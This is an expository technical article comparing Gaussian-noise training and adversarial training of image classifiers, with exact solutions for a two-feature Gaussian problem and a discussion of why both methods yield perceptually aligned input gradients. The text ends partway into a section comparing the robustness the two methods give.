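# Do Gaussian-noise training and adversarial training produce aligned gradients for the same reason?

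## Aligned gradients, the two training methods, and what would count as one mechanism

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a network that labels nearly every photograph correctly will often mislabel a copy with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes that a person would not notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Two training methods make networks less sensitive to these changes. Noise training adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each training image and keeps the original label. Adversarial training changes each training image, within a size limit, in whatever way most raises the classifier's loss, the number that training reduces and that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

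Both methods have a side effect on the classifier's input gradient, the derivative of its output with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which measures how fast the output changes with that value, so it can be displayed as a picture. An ordinary classifier's gradient usually looks like static, but after either kind of training it often shows the edges and parts of the object in the image. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, or aligned for short.

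The two training procedures have little in common, since Gaussian-noise training draws its perturbations at random and adversarial training searches for the worst one. Several researchers have still proposed a shared reason for the aligned gradients, but they disagree about what it is.

### Two forms of alignment

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reported the effect for adversarial training. They displayed the gradient of the loss for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They only scaled and clipped the gradient values for display. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks had no coherent pattern. Each gradient image came from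 evaluating the derivative once, at one natural image, so the alignment was visible in a single gradient.

The same paper contains the other form. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image a little in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the altered image and repeats for many steps, keeping the total change within a set distance of the start. With an ordinary network, this gives a noisy-looking version of the original picture, even though the network now assigns it to another class. With the adversarially trained networks, Tsipras and colleagues got pictures that a person could take for the other class. This required changes well beyond the training limits. On the reduced ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they trained against changes of Euclidean length at most 1 and then allowed changes of up to 40.

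A year later Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of a class, drew a starting image from it, and followed the gradient of an adversarially trained ImageNet network towards that class. The results were varied and recognisable, although the network classified only 45% of test images correctly. They scored 259 on the Inception Score, an automatic measure that rewards images which a separate network classifies confidently, against 233 for the dedicated image generator BigGAN. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and for which lower is better, scoring 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the high Inception Score partly to their images being, in effect, adversarial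 examples, which tend to fool other networks too.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the name "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used it for the iterated form, which they found in classifiers built with Gaussian noise. Other researchers use it for the single gradient image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) noted the two uses in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* and chose to let the term cover both.

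A classifier could show one form without the other, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other. A single gradient image depends on the classifier's behaviour at one natural image. The iterated form needs the gradient to stay informative along a path of altered images, many unlike anything in the training set. It also depends on the starting image, the step size and the output chosen to follow. Kaur and colleagues got better pictures by raising the raw score of the target class than by lowering the loss.

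Alignment in either form is also narrower than the word suggests. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests four strongly robust ImageNet classifiers on images designed to make classifiers disagree. Where an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one, but the paper's conclusion is that robustness does not guarantee human-aligned categorization.

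### The two losses

Write x for an image, as a list of d pixel values, y for its label, and L(x, y) for the loss. Ordinary training lowers the average of L(x, y) over the training images. Noise training lowers the average of

E[ L(x + v, y) ], with v drawn from N(0, σ²I),

so that every pixel receives its own independent disturbance with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Adversarial training lowers the average of

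max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the attack size. The norm ‖δ‖ is usually either the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the L-infinity norm, which is its largest change to any one pixel. An L2 attack can spend its whole budget on a few pixels. An L-infinity attack can alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues trained with an L2 limit of 0.314 and, separately, an L-infinity limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD stand in for it.

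The noise level σ and the attack size ε are not directly comparable. A noise vector has Euclidean length of about σ√d, or roughly 194 for a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.5. This is much longer than an L2 attack of size 1. But along any given direction, such as that of the gradient, the noise typically moves the image by only about σ, whereas the attack can move it by the full ε.

### What the loss leaves free

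Ordinary training puts hardly any limit on the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave a very short proof. A standard classifier computes a raw score fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, loss and accuracy stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x), and g can be any differentiable function. For example, if g(x) = t·x − f_cat(x), where t is a picture of a teapot, then the gradient of the "cat" logit is that teapot at every image.

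This trick does not change the gradient of the loss, because it leaves the loss itself unchanged. To change that gradient, Srinivas and Fleuret instead added to the loss a ripple a·sin(mx) with small height a and high frequency m. The ripple changes the loss by at most a, but it can change the slope in each pixel by as much as a·m. With a = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the change in the loss is negligible, while the slope can change by up to 10. They also noted that the loss gradient is close to zero wherever the classifier is already confident and right, so stray effects of random training can easily dominate it.

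The usual explanation for why robust training would do better is only partly right. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the attack inside the adversarial loss depends directly on the model's gradients, which makes them resistant to arbitrary manipulation. But noise training and adversarial training both compute their losses from softmax probabilities at shifted images, so adding the same function g to every logit leaves both losses exactly unchanged, and the teapot survives. A fine ripple also survives, because if it changes the loss by at most a at every image, it changes the loss's average over noise and its maximum over a ball by at most a.

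Both methods discourage steep slopes that persist over a distance comparable to σ or ε. Ordinary training does not penalise such slopes, since its loss depends only on the classifier's output at the training images. The other two losses do, because they are evaluated at x + v or x + δ, which lies some way along the slope. The rest of the tidiness in real gradients must have another source, presumably the network's architecture and the optimiser, neither of which tends to produce gradients that look like teapots.

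Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why ordinary gradients have any structure. They call these gradients highly structured, whereas Tsipras and colleagues saw noise; much of this literature relies on judgements by eye. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images. The logit gradient is then a score, the gradient of a log density, which points towards more probable images. They conjectured that gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit density resembles the true density of images in the class.

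To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One was an ordinary network, one had an added term that pushed its implicit density towards the true one (score matching), one had a term that did roughly the reverse, and one had a plain penalty on the size of the logit gradient. They then generated images by gradient ascent and labelled them with a separately trained classifier. The label matched the intended class for 59% of the ordinary network's images, 16% with the reversed term, 73% with score matching and 80% with the plain penalty. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks also looked more aligned, although none of the generated images was realistic. Srinivas and Fleuret had not expected the plain penalty to score highest and left the reason open. They also conjectured that score matching and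 adversarial training might have similar outcomes, but did not test this.

### Three things "the same mechanism" can mean

The success of the plain penalty matters because both robust training methods are, roughly, gradient penalties. One thing "same mechanism" can mean, then, is a shared penalty. For small ε, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed, the worst-case loss is approximately

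L(x, y) + ε‖∇L‖,

where the norm of the gradient is the dual of the attack's norm. For an L2 attack it is the L2 norm. For an L-infinity attack it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, because the attacker can push every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and all the effects add up.

Random noise behaves differently, since its helpful and harmful pushes cancel on average. The leading term that remains is σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all pixels. In a network with the common ReLU units the logits are linear in patches, and inside one patch that sum works out as

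Σⱼ pⱼ‖∇log pⱼ‖².

So noise training penalises the squared L2 length of the log-probability gradients, averaged over the classes, while L2 adversarial training penalises the unsquared length for the correct class alone. These two penalties are closely related, and the L1 penalty that comes from an L-infinity attack is less similar to them.

Finding two networks with gradients of equal size, only one of which has aligned gradients, would count against the claim that this penalty explains alignment. So would finding that a direct gradient penalty fails to align gradients, but the CIFAR-100 result mildly supports the claim on that point. Even if the claim holds, the explanation is incomplete, because limiting a gradient's length does not determine its direction, and a short gradient can still look like random noise.

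The claim of a shared geometry is that both methods leave the classifier with gradients that run along the data manifold, a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. Natural images presumably lie on or near this surface, and most directions lead off it into static. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small noise, having gradients along the manifold is equivalent to off-manifold robustness, which means that the output changes less when an image leaves the surface than when it moves along it. A noise-trained network with recognisable gradients that pointed mostly off the manifold would be a counterexample, and so would gradients that ran along it but were not recognisable. However, nobody knows where the manifold is. Srinivas and colleagues estimated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, so an apparent counterexample might only reflect a bad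 estimate. It is also unclear whether a shared geometry counts as a mechanism, since two unrelated causes could produce gradients that run along the manifold.

The strongest claim is that both methods drive the gradient towards that of the true class probabilities p(y|x), which an ideal classifier with full knowledge of the data would assign. Srinivas and colleagues proved that an ideal classifier's gradients lie along the manifold, specifically the part that carries information about the class. Two methods that share this target would therefore both produce gradients along the manifold, but producing such gradients doesn't show that they share the target.

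For photographs nobody has the true probabilities, so Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with the score of the class instead. By Bayes' rule

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x),

and the score is only the first term on the right. It includes whatever makes an image look natural regardless of its class, which the true target subtracts. A close match with the score is thus weaker support than it may seem.

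The shared target is more plausible for noise training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier that minimises the noise loss gives the true class probabilities for noisy images, so its target is a blurred version of the right one. Adversarial training has no such guarantee. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. The most accurate classifier pools the weak features, but a linear classifier trained against L-infinity attacks relies on the reliable one alone, so its gradient points in a quite different direction from the ideal one. On real images, a similar difference would appear as two networks, one from each method, whose gradients both look aligned but differ consistently, even with more training data.

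*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) states that robust training tends to produce aligned gradients and that training directly for aligned gradients can add robustness. Both statements are compatible with all three claims, so they do not help to choose among them.

### Noise in training and noise at test time

One can train a network on noisy images, or average any trained network's gradients over many noisy copies of the image being examined. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried both in *SmoothGrad*, about a year before the report on adversarial training. Averaging over about 50 copies, with noise at 10 to 20% of the pixel range, made an ImageNet network's gradient maps visibly cleaner. They suggested that the derivative of a class score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. When they added to an image noise with standard deviation 0.01,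 too little for a person to see, the derivative at a single pixel changed a great deal.

No training loss rules out this kind of ripple, but Gaussian averaging removes it very effectively. Averaging multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of frequency m along one direction by exp(−m²σ²/2), which is about four parts in a million at σ = 0.1 and m = 50.

Smilkov and colleagues also found that training with noise sharpened the maps even without averaging afterwards, and that combining noise training with averaging gave the best result. They judged this by eye, on one MNIST network and one ImageNet network. The finding is still direct evidence that noise training alone can change a single gradient image.

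Averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input at test time produces a different classifier, the smoothed classifier, whose gradient is exactly the average of the network's gradients at those copies. Kaur and colleagues made their pictures with smoothed classifiers whose underlying networks had also gone through noise training, so either the averaging or the training could be responsible for the result. When they cut the number of noisy copies per step from 20 to one, the pictures were only slightly less developed, which suggests that averaging was not the main cause. This test does not fully remove averaging, though, because using a fresh noise vector at each of 300 steps amounts to some averaging along the path.

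Adversarial training has no counterpart to this step, so a fair comparison uses each network's own gradient, with no noise added at test time. Smoothed gradients alone don't show how much of the alignment came from training.

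## A two-feature problem in which both methods can be solved exactly

In one simple setting, we can use a few lines of algebra to derive the classifier that each training method produces. An image here is a short list of numbers, called features. The two classes are equally common, and each is a Gaussian cloud: N(+μ, Σ) for class +1 and N(−μ, Σ) for class −1. The vector μ is half the difference between the average images of the two classes. The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread of each cloud, and its diagonal entries are the variances of the features. A linear classifier has a vector w with one weight per feature and answers with the sign of w·x, so its input gradient is w at every image.

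The problem has two features, with μ = (1, 0.1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). The large feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint feature averages ±0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both averages lie one standard deviation from zero, so the features are equally informative, and a classifier that uses either one alone misclassifies 15.9% of examples. In a photograph, the large feature might be a shape that varies a lot and the faint one a weak but very regular texture.

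For an image of class y, the product y(w·x) has mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The classifier errs when the product is negative, which happens with probability

Φ( −w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best w makes the ratio as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ μ, or w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ. (The length of w does not affect the sign of w·x, so only its direction matters here.) In the example this is w = (1, 10), and the error falls to 7.9%.

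The weight on the faint feature is ten times the weight on the large one, although the classes differ ten times more in the large one. A picture of this w would look very little like μ, and the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.20, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Similarity to μ is a crude but reasonable stand-in for perceptual alignment, since a picture of μ would show how the average members of the two classes differ.

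### Noise and L2 attacks give the same weights

Gaussian noise of level σ adds an independent variance of σ² to every feature, so it turns Σ into Σ + σ²I and leaves μ alone. The best weights for noisy images are therefore

w ∝ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ.

When Σ is diagonal, noise training multiplies the clean weight of a feature with variance s by s/(s + σ²). With σ = 0.5, this factor is 0.8 for the large feature and 0.038 for the faint one. The weights become (0.80, 0.38), and their cosine similarity with μ is 0.94.

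An L2 attacker lowers y(w·x) most by moving the image straight against w (or along it, for class −1), and a move of length ε lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. The best classifier now maximises

(w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw).

At the maximum, μ − εw/‖w‖₂ is proportional to Σw. Since the length of w is free, we can choose it so that the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives

(Σ + (ε/‖w‖₂) I) w = μ.

This is the noise solution with σ² = ε/‖w‖₂. So L2 adversarial training at size ε and noise training at level σ give the same w whenever

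ε = σ²‖(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ‖₂.

As σ grows from zero without limit, the matching ε rises steadily from 0 toward ‖μ‖₂, so each noise level matches exactly one attack size below ‖μ‖₂, and vice versa. Above ‖μ‖₂, an attacker can push the two clouds onto each other, and no classifier does better than guessing. In the example, σ = 0.5 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.22.

| Noise level σ | Best w | Cosine with μ | Error on clean images | L2 attack size with the same w |
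|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 0.20 | 7.9% | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 5.0) | 0.29 | 9.0% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | (0.94, 1.38) | 0.64 | 12.8% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.38) | 0.94 | 14.8% | 0.22 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.10) | 0.995 | 15.4% | 0.51 |

The classifiers in the last rows barely use the faint feature, and their error is close to the 15.9% of the large feature alone, but they are much harder to attack. Under an L2 attack of size 0.22, the clean classifier errs 56% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the classifier in the σ = 0.5 row errs 21% of the time.

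The attack half of this result follows from a theorem that Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved for any attack norm. Their proof has the attacker move every image of class +1 by the same vector −z and every image of class −1 by +z. The classes become N(±(μ − z), Σ), and no classifier can beat the best one for that pair. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that for the attacker's best z a linear classifier reaches this bound, so a neural network could not do better. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated the theorem in a convenient form. The best weights are

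w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) over ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

For the L2 norm, the minimising z is σ²w, which gives the formula above. Dan and colleagues also write the classifier when there is no attack as sign(μᵀx), but that holds only when Σ is a multiple of the identity. Their theorem gives the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ at ε = 0.

Noise training thus spreads the two clouds out, and an L2 attack pulls them together. For a linear classifier the two changes are equivalent, because both lower the same ratio of mean to spread. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) noted this connection for Σ = I in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. In that case an L2 attack only multiplies μ by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂, and they remark that this shrinkage can also be interpreted as added noise. They allow one class to be more common than the other, which moves the best decision threshold away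 from zero. Noise at the matching level moves the threshold by the same amount as the attack, so the two methods agree on the whole decision boundary, not only its direction.

The same result holds when training minimises a smooth loss, as real training does, instead of the error rate. For the logistic loss (the two-class version of the usual cross-entropy loss), setting the derivative of the average attacked loss to zero and integrating by parts against the Gaussian density again shows that μ − εw/‖w‖₂ is proportional to Σw. The direction of w and the rule linking ε to σ are therefore unchanged.

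When Σ = I, the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the clean weights are already proportional to μ and neither noise nor an L2 attack changes their direction. The change in the gradient therefore depends on the features having unequal variances or being correlated. Bhagoji and colleagues trace non-robust features, meaning features that help on clean data but that an attacker can easily reverse, to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the norm defined by the data's covariance. The faint feature in the example is non-robust in this sense. A step of 0.1 has the same L2 size along either feature, but it is a whole standard deviation of the faint feature and only a tenth of a standard deviation of the large one.

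The result supports the claim that the two methods share a mechanism, but it counts against the version in which both move the gradient towards that of the true class probabilities. In this problem the true log-odds of class +1 are 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, so their gradient points along (1, 10), which has cosine 0.20 with μ. Training with noise or L2 attacks moves the direction of w towards μ and away from this true gradient. Noise training does reach the true gradient for noisy images, and L2 training reaches the same vector without any noise in its loss.

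Srinivas and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by defining the ideal classifier on a perturbed version of the data. They do this because, when data are confined to a surface, the true class probabilities are undefined away from it. In the two-feature problem, the ideal gradient would then depend on the amount of perturbation. It would be close to (1, 10) for a small perturbation and close to μ for a large one.

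### L-infinity attacks remove features

An L-infinity attacker can move every feature by ε at once, and so lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁. When Σ is diagonal, the same steps as before apply to each feature separately:

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0) / Σᵢᵢ.

Each mean shrinks towards zero by ε, or to exactly zero if it is smaller than ε, and is then divided by the variance. Statisticians call the shrinking step soft thresholding, and Dobriban and colleagues derived it for identity covariance. With ε = 0.1 the example gives w = (0.9, 0), so the faint feature gets zero weight.

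Noise training cannot do this at any noise level. In the example, its weight on the faint feature is always more than a tenth of its weight on the large one, and the ratio approaches a tenth as σ grows. In general, noise shrinks a feature's clean weight by a factor that depends only on the feature's variance, whereas the factor for an L-infinity attack depends only on its mean. Both methods shrink the faint feature's weight more than the large one's because the faint feature has both a small variance and a small mean.

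The cosine does not reflect this difference, since (0.9, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with μ, the same as noise training at σ = 1. A feature with a tiny mean contributes almost nothing to the cosine, whether or not the classifier uses it.

With many weak features, as in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, the difference becomes large. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) proves the Gaussian version for two groups of features with equal variance, where the means are above ε in one group and below it in the other. Suppose there is one strong feature with mean 1 and 10,000 weak ones with mean 0.05, all with variance 1. The weak features together carry five times the signal of the strong one. Noise training at any level leaves the weights proportional to the means, so w is parallel to μ. L-infinity training at ε = 0.1 keeps only the strong feature,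 so the cosine between w and μ is about 0.20. The error on clean data is then 15.9%, compared with less than one in a million for noise training.

Dan and colleagues give a similar pair of problems. Both have identity covariance and a mean vector of length 6, but one spreads the mean evenly over all d features and the other puts it in a single feature. The two are equally easy on clean data. Under an L-infinity attack of size 6/√d, the evenly spread problem becomes impossible, while the concentrated one stays almost as easy when d is large. Gaussian noise and L2 attacks don't depend on the choice of axes, so each makes the two problems harder by the same amount.

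Correlated features have no such simple rule. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) treats the L-infinity case for a general Σ and again proves that no nonlinear classifier beats the best linear one. The weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where every entry of z is at most ε in absolute value, but finding z requires solving a small optimisation problem over all features together. A feature with a small mean can keep some weight because it helps cancel the variation in another. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the thresholding rule does not strictly apply to them. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks have sparser gradients after L-infinity training.

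### Data that fill only part of the space

Both clouds so far have some spread in every direction. Natural images probably do not, and we can represent this in the linear problem by giving the data no spread in some directions. Suppose the images lie in a subspace, and let v be any vector perpendicular to that subspace. Adding v to w does not change w·x for any image x, so the ordinary training loss is the same for every v. Gradient descent on a linear classifier also never changes the perpendicular part of w, because each update is a combination of training images. If the initial weights were random, this random part stays in the input gradient after training.

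Noise training removes v, the part of w perpendicular to the data subspace. Noisy images leave the subspace, so v adds σ²‖v‖² to the variance of w·x and nothing to the mean, and the best choice is v = 0. Training against L2 attacks also removes v, because v lengthens w without improving the classification. Srinivas and colleagues make a corresponding argument for weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of w. Weight decay keeps the weights of a linear model within the span of the training images, so changing an image perpendicular to that span has no effect on the output. In this problem, the results for noise training and L2 training both support the claim that robust gradients share a geometry in which they run along the data manifold.

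L-infinity attacks fit this claim less well. Dobriban and colleagues show that when the data leave some coordinates at zero, so that their subspace lines up with the axes, classifiers that ignore those coordinates are optimal for any attack norm. Suppose instead that all images lie on the line through (2, 1), with one class centred at (2, 1) and the other at (−2, −1). Noise training and L2 adversarial training both give w ∝ (2, 1), which lies on the line. For a fixed w·(2, 1), an L-infinity attack is weakest when ‖w‖₁ is smallest, which gives w ∝ (1, 0). One fifth of this w's squared length is perpendicular to the line.

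So even with a flat manifold and unlimited data, L-infinity training can leave a gradient that points partly off the manifold. Real image manifolds are unlikely to line up with the pixel axes.

### Small perturbations in networks

A network's gradient changes from image to image, and no exact solution is available. For small perturbations, though, we can expand the loss around each image to see what each method adds to it. For noise, the leading term is the one already mentioned, (σ²/2) tr H. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and its trace tr H is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel.

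For the cross-entropy loss with logits fⱼ and probabilities pⱼ, the trace splits into two parts:

tr H = Σⱼ pⱼ‖∇log pⱼ‖² + Σⱼ (pⱼ − 1[j = y]) Δfⱼ.

Here 1[j = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and Δfⱼ is the sum of the second derivatives of logit j. The first sum, called the Gauss–Newton part, is the penalty already found for ReLU networks. It is never negative and does not depend on the label. The second sum is the curvature of the logits, weighted by the network's prediction errors. It is zero wherever a ReLU network is linear.

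*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives a different reason for dropping the curvature part, which also covers smooth networks. If the network's probabilities equal the true ones, then pⱼ − 1[j = y] averages to zero over the possible labels of each image. With small noise, the best network differs from this ideal only by order σ², so the curvature part matters only at the next order. Bishop derived the result first for squared error, where the remaining penalty is the squared derivative of the outputs, and then for cross-entropy with separate outputs q between 0 and 1, where the penalty is ‖∇q‖²/(q(1 − q)) for each output. For two classes, the cross-entropy penalty agrees with the Gauss–Newton part.

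Dropping the curvature part is also necessary in practice when the penalty is used in place of noise. Bishop pointed out that the full term has no lower bound, so a network could in principle keep reducing it by bending its output ever more sharply at images where its prediction is wrong. The remaining part is a sum of squares, so it cannot fall below zero.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, derived a related formula that holds at any noise level. The rate at which the noise loss rises with the noise variance (σ² here, σ in their paper) is half the average dot product of the network's ∇log p(y|x) and the score of the noisy images in class y. At zero noise, integrating by parts turns this into half the average trace of the Hessian, which confirms the factor σ²/2.

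For attacks, the expansion gives the penalty of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which is ε‖∇L‖₂ for L2 attacks and ε‖∇L‖₁ for L-infinity attacks. They proved that ‖∇L‖₁ grows as the square root of the number of pixel values for many standard architectures at random initialization, so a fixed L-infinity limit gives a stronger penalty on larger images. In trained networks, they found a close one-to-one relationship between average gradient norm and adversarial vulnerability, and concluded that an essential part of the vulnerability is a first-order effect.

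The L2 and noise penalties can be compared directly for two classes. Let g be the gradient of the log-odds at some image and q the probability of class +1 there, and assume the network's probabilities are correct. Averaged over the two possible labels, the penalties at that image are

noise: (σ²/2) q(1 − q)‖g‖²

L2 attack: 2ε q(1 − q)‖g‖.

A small increase in ‖g‖ raises the loss by the same amount under both methods when ε = σ²‖g‖/2. In the Gaussian problem the log-odds gradient is 2w, so the condition becomes ε = σ²‖w‖, which is the exact rule from before.

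In a network, ‖g‖ differs between images, so no single ε matches a given σ. Noise training at a fixed level acts like a larger attack where the log-odds are steep and like a smaller one where they are nearly flat. Both methods shorten gradients, but noise training acts more strongly on the longest ones. The two methods agree exactly in the linear problem partly because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere.

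### Where the expansion fails

Expanding the exact noise solution to first order in σ² gives w ≈ Σ⁻¹μ − σ²Σ⁻²μ, which requires σ² to be much smaller than the smallest variance in the data. That variance is 0.01 here, so σ should be well below 0.1. At σ = 0.5 the approximation gives (0.75, −240), while the exact answer is (0.80, 0.38). One of the three procedures that Bishop calls equivalent for small noise can fail in this way, because it trains without noise and then corrects the weights once. Minimising the loss together with the penalty is safer. For a linear model with squared error, the expansion of the loss stops after the quadratic term, so the penalty is exact at any σ.

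The expansion fails in a different way when the loss has rapid ripples. The ripple from the previous section, with height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 along one pixel, has a second derivative of up to 100,000. For noise with σ = 0.1, the expansion therefore predicts a change in the loss of up to 500. For an L2 attack of size 1, it predicts an increase of up to 10. In both cases, the ripple can change the loss by at most 0.002, because it stays between −0.001 and 0.001.

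A direct penalty on the gradient is therefore much stricter about ripples than noise training or adversarial training. This may partly explain why the plain gradient penalty did so well in Srinivas and Fleuret's CIFAR-100 experiment. It also makes success with a gradient penalty weaker evidence about the other two methods than the formulas imply.

The expansion is also inaccurate for attacks on images that the classifier labels confidently. Suppose the log-odds of the correct class are 6, which gives a loss of 0.0025, and an attack can lower them by 5. The expansion predicts an attacked loss of 0.015, but the true value is 0.31, about twenty times larger. The error arises because the expansion uses the slope of the loss at the original image, which is tiny, while the actual slope grows as the perturbation grows. In a network, the gradient usually changes direction too, which is why practical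 adversarial training takes several steps to find a perturbation.

ReLU networks complicate the analysis of noise because noise at the levels used in practice moves an image across many linear regions, and the kinks between them act as curvature. Bishop's argument covers this curvature only if the network's probabilities are close to the true ones, so it does not cover a network that has memorised its training labels.

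### Three ways to match σ to ε

Comparing the two methods in an experiment requires a rule for choosing σ and ε together. The rules in the table below serve different purposes, and for photographs their results differ by a large factor. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388.

| What the rule equalises | Relation | σ for ε = 3 on a 224 × 224 colour image | ε for σ = 0.5 in the two-feature problem |
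|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | ε = σ√d | 0.008 | 0.71 |
| Shift towards the decision boundary | ε = 2.33σ | 1.3 | 1.16 |
| Trained linear classifier | ε = σ²‖w‖₂ | depends on the data | 0.22 |

The simplest rule is to set the typical length of the noise vector equal to ε. For ε = 3, this gives σ ≈ 0.008, about two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Almost all of the noise vector's length lies in directions that hardly affect the classifier. The rule therefore suits experiments that test whether a perturbation's direction matters when its size is fixed, but we learn little about robustness from it.

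The equal-shift rule is based only on movement towards the decision boundary, which is typically about σ for noise and ε for an L2 attack. If the boundary is nearly flat close to an image, noise causes at most 1% errors when the boundary is at least 2.33σ away, since a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. At a distance of 3, the classifier therefore tolerates attacks of size up to 3 and, with at most 1% errors, noise up to σ ≈ 1.3. If the allowed error rate is 10%, the factor is 1.28 and the largest σ is 2.3, while at 0.1% the factor is 3.09 and the largest σ is 0.97.

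Noise with σ = 1.3 has a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white. This is the noise level that a classifier with a flat boundary at that distance would withstand, but only measurement can show how far real boundaries lie from images. For L-infinity attacks, the rule also depends on the shape of the gradient, because the shift is ε‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. With ε = 4/255, the shift lies between 0.016, for a gradient concentrated in one pixel, and 6.1, for one spread evenly over the image.

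In the two-feature problem, the equal-shift rule pairs σ = 0.5 with an attack of size 1.16. This is larger than ‖μ‖₂ = 1.005, so no classifier is robust to the attack. Noise training at σ = 0.5 still works well enough, because it finds the best weights without requiring their error to be as low as 1%.

The remaining rule picks the ε that would have trained the same classifier, and the result depends on the data. For small σ the matching ε grows with σ², whereas under the other two rules it grows with σ. For large σ it levels off at ‖μ‖₂. In terms of the log-odds gradient g, the rule is σ = √(2ε/‖g‖₂). With ε = 3, the rule gives σ ≈ 2.4 for a classifier whose log-odds change by 1 per unit of distance, and σ ≈ 0.24 for one whose log-odds change by 100. This rule is the relevant one for testing whether the two methods produce the same gradients, but it gives no single match for photographs,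 because ‖g‖₂ varies between images and changes during training.

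## Whether the two methods give the same robustness

If both methods produce aligned gradients for the same reason, the resulting networks should also respond similarly to changes in their input images. Robustness is easier to compare than alignment because it can be measured by counting errors rather than judged by eye. In the linear problem, noise training and L2 adversarial training could give the same classifier, and so the same robustness. The two methods' robustness matches only partly for real networks. The main direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2021, and all used convolutional networks.

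### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The equal-shift rule from the linear problem treats the decision boundary near an image as flat. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong at noise level σ, the rule puts the boundary at distance

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the rule to test whether adversarial examples lie closer to images than expected from a network's errors in noise. If the boundary is flat, a classifier that misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must have an error at distance 0.23 from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so its noisy copies typically lie 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

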